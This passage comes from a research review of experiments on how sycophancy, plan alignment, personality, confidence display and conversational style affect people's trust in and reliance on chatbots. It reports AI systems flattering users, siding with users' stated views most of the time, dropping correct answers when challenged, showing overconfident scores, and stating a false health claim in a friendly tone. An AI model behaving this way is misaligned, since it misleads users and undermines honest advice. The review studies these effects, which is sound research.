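More seriously, Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 participants (41 per cent), some because they had not followed the instructions and others because their flattering model had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The malfunction could only remove people from the group using the flattering model, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The flattery was also so exaggerated that many participants noticed something was wrong, and Carro acknowledges that they may have disliked the model's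 tone more than its agreement with them.

Participants also filled in Hoffman's trust scale before and after the task. Trust rose among users of standard ChatGPT and fell among users of the flattering version, but the fall was statistically significant only for those Carro had given the correct answers. This makes it hard to accept Carro's conclusion that people distrust flattery whether or not they can check the facts.

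Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three preregistered experiments (planned in writing before data collection) with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

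People who received support became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, reports that trust in the AI's performance was 6 to 8 per cent higher and moral trust 6 to 9 per cent higher.

These two increases are about the same size, even though the researchers varied only whether the AI took the participant's side. A change meant to affect alignment therefore also changed how competent the AI seemed. This can be reasonable, because someone who believes they behaved well has reason to think that an adviser who agrees is a good judge of behavior.

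In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 participants discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Each person talked to a chatbot running one of four versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one with no special instructions, one mildly flattering and one strongly flattering.

Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26. Neither flattering version gained significantly more trust than the default, possibly because the default was already quite agreeable. In separate tests, the default chose the answer that matched a user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time.

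Another test measured how well the four versions stuck to correct answers when a user kept challenging them. The accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9 per cent of questions and the strongly flattering one on 8.7 per cent. The participants could not have discovered this difference, since they were discussing opinions. They also rated the accuracy-first version as much less respectful, so Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether participants trusted it less because it disagreed or because it sounded rude.

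Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to separate the effects of agreement and tone. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09 out of 7, compared with 3.71 when it presented both sides), but less authentic when it praised people (3.55, compared with 4.03).

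This could explain why Carro's blatant flatterer lost trust. However, participants rated the praising chatbot only 0.16 points higher than the neutral one on a seven-point measure of how complimentary and friendly it was, so they can hardly have noticed the praise. The clearest results are about authenticity, and Sun and Wang estimated the effect on trust with a statistical model that treats authenticity as a cause of trust.

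| Experiment | People | What they discussed | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | 100 | Factual questions | Lower for a model that always agreed |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | Personal conflicts | Higher for an AI that took their side |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | Policy opinions | Lower for an accuracy-first model; no clear effect of extra flattery |
| Sun and Wang | 224 | Self-driving cars | Agreement seemed to help in a neutral tone but not with praise |

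The topics probably explain more of the disagreement than the tone does. Someone who asks when Napoleon died can easily see that a model that agrees with every guess is useless. But a person who asks whether they were unfair to a friend can't look up the answer, and may take agreement as a sign that the AI understands the situation. If combining praise with agreement always backfired, strong flattery should have reduced trust in the model in Naveed and Fain's discussions of opinions, but it did not. None of these researchers gave the same flattering model to one group with factual questions and another with personal ones, so this explanation remains untested.

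### Plans and personalities that match the user

Agreement with a user's opinions is only one form of alignment. Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, varied whether a system did what the user wanted. Eighteen people described a strategy for the board game Risk in their own words, and the system planned moves for them. It followed their strategy in one mode, ignored the strategy and tried to win in another, and deliberately worked against them in a third.

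Every participant tried all three modes. They rated the one that followed their strategy higher for alignment and trust, and also for transparency and usability. The sample is very small, and the 54 ratings for each measure are not independent because each person gave three. The reported significance levels therefore hold only if the analysis compared each person's ratings across the three modes.

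Alrashedy and colleagues set out to vary only how the system treated the strategy, but transparency and usability also increased, so the elements did not change one at a time. Participants may have liked the helpful mode and rated it highly on everything. But a plan is also easier to understand when it carries out the user's own idea, and a system is hard to use when it does the opposite of what the user asks.

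The mode that only tried to win is the most useful comparison for a theory of trust. A player who wanted to win might reasonably trust it more than a mode that followed a bad strategy, but one who wanted to try out their own idea would trust it less. Experiments on alignment therefore need to establish which goal people have.

In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), 150 people planned a trip with a chatbot that expressed five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, at a low, medium or high level. People trusted the medium version more than the low one. They also considered the medium version more intelligent and likeable than the high one, but did not trust it significantly more.

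Rahman and Desai also found that people thought better of a chatbot whose personality was closer to their own. They calculated this match from each person's answers about their own traits instead of assigning it at random. People with moderate traits will be closest to the medium chatbot, which was the most popular version and may have been popular for other reasons. The matching results are therefore more like survey evidence than the results for the three levels are.

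Similarity between a chatbot's personality and the user's is also only loosely related to alignment as an element of trust. A quiet, disorganised traveller may be better served by a brisk, well-organised chatbot, because it will make sure the hotel is booked.

None of these researchers varied ease of use by itself. To do that, they would have to give two groups identical answers but make one group work harder to get them, for example by having it fill in a form before every question. Such an experiment would avoid the ceiling effect in the Norwegian customer-service survey.

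### Errors and misstated confidence

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people also reacted strongly to evidence about dependability. Among participants who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when they learned that its answer was right and fell by an average of 1.42 points, about three times as much, when they learned that it was wrong.

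The size of this effect depends on how much participants already knew about the chatbot. They had seen it answer only one question, so one mistake meant it had been wrong every time. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year would probably react less to its latest error, unless the error was serious.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept an AI's accuracy at 70 per cent and varied only the confidence it displayed. They asked 126 people to identify the city in each of a series of photographs, choosing from three options. Participants guessed, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI's average confidence was 60 per cent for one group, 70 per cent for another and 80 per cent for the third.

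Only 12 of the 42 people whose AI gave underconfident scores realised this, as did only 11 of the 42 whose AI gave overconfident scores. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate. They also showed participants which of the AI's suggestions were right and how well it had done overall. About three-quarters of the people whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised this.

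Learning that an AI's confidence scores were inaccurate apparently also made people trust its predictions about photographs somewhat less. They rated the predictions of the overconfident and underconfident AIs at 4.42 on average, compared with 5.01 for the AI with accurate confidence scores, although all three were right equally often.

The information was true and helped people notice a real fault, but it also led them to reject good advice, so their final answers did not improve overall. Transparency about one quality of a system can lower people's opinion of another quality that has not changed.

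The confidence scores are also relevant to predictability. Someone who knows that an AI is right 70 per cent of the time still doesn't know which answers to doubt. Accurate confidence scores would help them predict its mistakes, and the misleading scores made this harder. But participants mostly didn't notice the difference, so the first experiment cannot show what happens to trust when people realise that a system is unpredictable.

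A more direct test would give people a chatbot that sometimes changed its answer to the same question. Sun and Wang's experiment included something fairly close to the opposite case, a chatbot that kept presenting both sides whatever the user said. When the tone was neutral, participants found it less authentic than the chatbot that moved towards the user's opinion. This suggests that people do not always prefer consistency when it conflicts with agreement.

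### Whether surface cues matter more

Aditya Gulati and Nuria Oliver argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that lists of what makes AI trustworthy are a poor guide to why people trust it. One such list, the European Union's, includes transparency, fairness and accountability. Gulati and Oliver think that fluent, human-like language, quick and consistent answers, and convenience act as mental shortcuts, leading people to assume, for example, that a chatbot that writes well is knowledgeable.

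If this is right, better information could even reduce trust. A user who learns how often a chatbot makes mistakes, or where its training data came from, may lose a comforting illusion. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople, who can win a customer's confidence while working for somebody else.

Their list partly overlaps with the five elements. Consistency is close to predictability, and convenience is close to ease of use. They also suggest that people trust convenient chatbots partly because the chatbots "work", which is a matter of dependability. The main disagreement is about transparency and fairness, and about whether people have good reasons for their trust.

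Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested part of this argument in an experiment that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told 477 participants they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question and received a wrong answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer was that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

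People found false information about ginger more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This supports Gulati and Oliver, since a friendly style is not evidence that a claim is true. It would be useful to know whether the same style also makes people more likely to believe correct answers. If it does, a conversational style increases trust whether or not the answers are correct, and a good health assistant would benefit from it too.

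Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the information, some could choose whether to click, and some had no such option. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who just saw the icon.

Nearly half of the people who could choose to verify did so. They may already have been more sceptical, so checking might not be what lowered their trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. The button also made the chatbot slightly harder to use, but one extra click seems unlikely to lower trust more than finding out that a medical claim was false.

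These results agree with those of Warren and colleagues. In both experiments, small labels and icons, which people can see without doing anything, had little effect on trust, which changed much more when people found out whether the answer was right. Gulati and Oliver may therefore be right about transparency in the form of a notice at the bottom of the screen, but not about transparency that helps people check an answer.

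The field study *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence about appearances, though it did not assign people to systems at random. It surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had its own chatbot. The university had mostly customised what users saw, including the logo and colours, and made only small changes to the underlying system. The 116 people who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more and thought it made up less information.

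The university's name may have reassured users. ChatGPT also constantly displayed a reminder that it could make mistakes, whereas the university's chatbot gave its warning only on the login page. Without a constant reminder to look for invented facts, people may have noticed fewer of them. But the university also kept their conversations out of the data used to train models, which is a good reason to trust it more with private information. Hannig and colleagues can't tell from their results how much of the extra trust came from the university's logo.

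Surface cues do not always affect trust much. The confidence labels and source icons in the screenshot experiment changed trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and trust in Rahman and Desai's travel chatbot did not rise steadily as the chatbot expressed more personality.

Gulati and Oliver's argument is most convincing when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Before Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were correct, participants trusted a chatbot with a correct answer only 0.08 standard deviations more than one with a wrong answer, which left plenty of room for style to influence them. Afterwards, correctness mattered more than anything else the researchers had varied. None of these experiments varied how fair the chatbot was, so the claim about fairness needs different evidence.

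### Ratings and reliance

People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. In the survey of American ChatGPT users, trust was only weakly related to how often they used it. Li and colleagues recorded whether people adopted the AI's advice, which is a better measure of reliance than frequency of use. These are the results of their first experiment, in which the AI was right 70 per cent of the time for every group.

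| Average confidence shown | Trust in the AI's overall capability | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.93 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 5.19 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 5.22 | 70% | 7.2 points |

People with the overconfident AI adopted its advice far more often than people with the underconfident one, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, but they trusted its capability only slightly more, a gap of less than 0.4. With only 42 people in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a real but small difference in trust. Even so, a researcher who had collected only ratings would have missed most of the effect of the confidence scores.

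People who used the overconfident AI accepted more of its mistakes, while those who used the underconfident one rejected more of its correct suggestions. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group with accurate confidence scores.

Participants were not necessarily inconsistent when their trust and reliance differed, because a trust rating sums up an impression of the whole system, whereas each decision was about one photograph with a confidence figure beside it. Two people with the same opinion of an AI can act differently if one sees 85 per cent confidence and the other sees 55.

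Carro's experiment showed the reverse pattern, in which people relied on a model they did not trust. Of the participants who used the flattering model and never learned the correct answers, 16 followed it on all three questions. All but one of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and most said this was because it tended to agree with them. Following it may only have meant keeping their own guesses, as they would have done anyway.

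Researchers who count how often people follow an AI's advice also need to know what those people would have done alone. Li and colleagues knew this because participants guessed before seeing the AI's suggestion, which often differed from their guess. When an AI always agrees with people, they can't show that they trust it more than themselves.

Laboratory tasks also involve very little risk. A participant who misidentifies a city loses almost nothing, but trust matters most when a mistake could do harm. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, instead studied 51 gig drivers, who use their own cars to carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber. The researchers gave the drivers an AI tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn, then tracked their trust in it over time.

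The tool presented its estimates in four ways. One gave an average for the week, and another an average for each day. The other two added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. One of these also used more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

Chen and colleagues expected the ranges to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors, but drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more. This may be because they compared the estimates with their earnings. A driver who makes $520 may feel misled by an estimate of $600, but not by a range of $450 to $700. Being open about uncertainty may have made the tool seem more dependable, but it also made the estimates harder to prove wrong. A range wide enough to cover every possible week would not help drivers plan.

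Drivers' trust and their willingness to rely on the tool both depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. However, more detailed estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. The study tested four versions with only 51 drivers, so the differences between versions need to be replicated in a larger study.

The result is also a reason to check how each question is worded. Chen and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the AI's actions, which sounds almost the same as a willingness to rely on it. If drivers answered the two differently, they may have taken the trust questions to be about how good the tool was. A driver could doubt its estimates and still be willing to follow its schedule, because gig companies disclose so little about demand that drivers would often have to guess without it.
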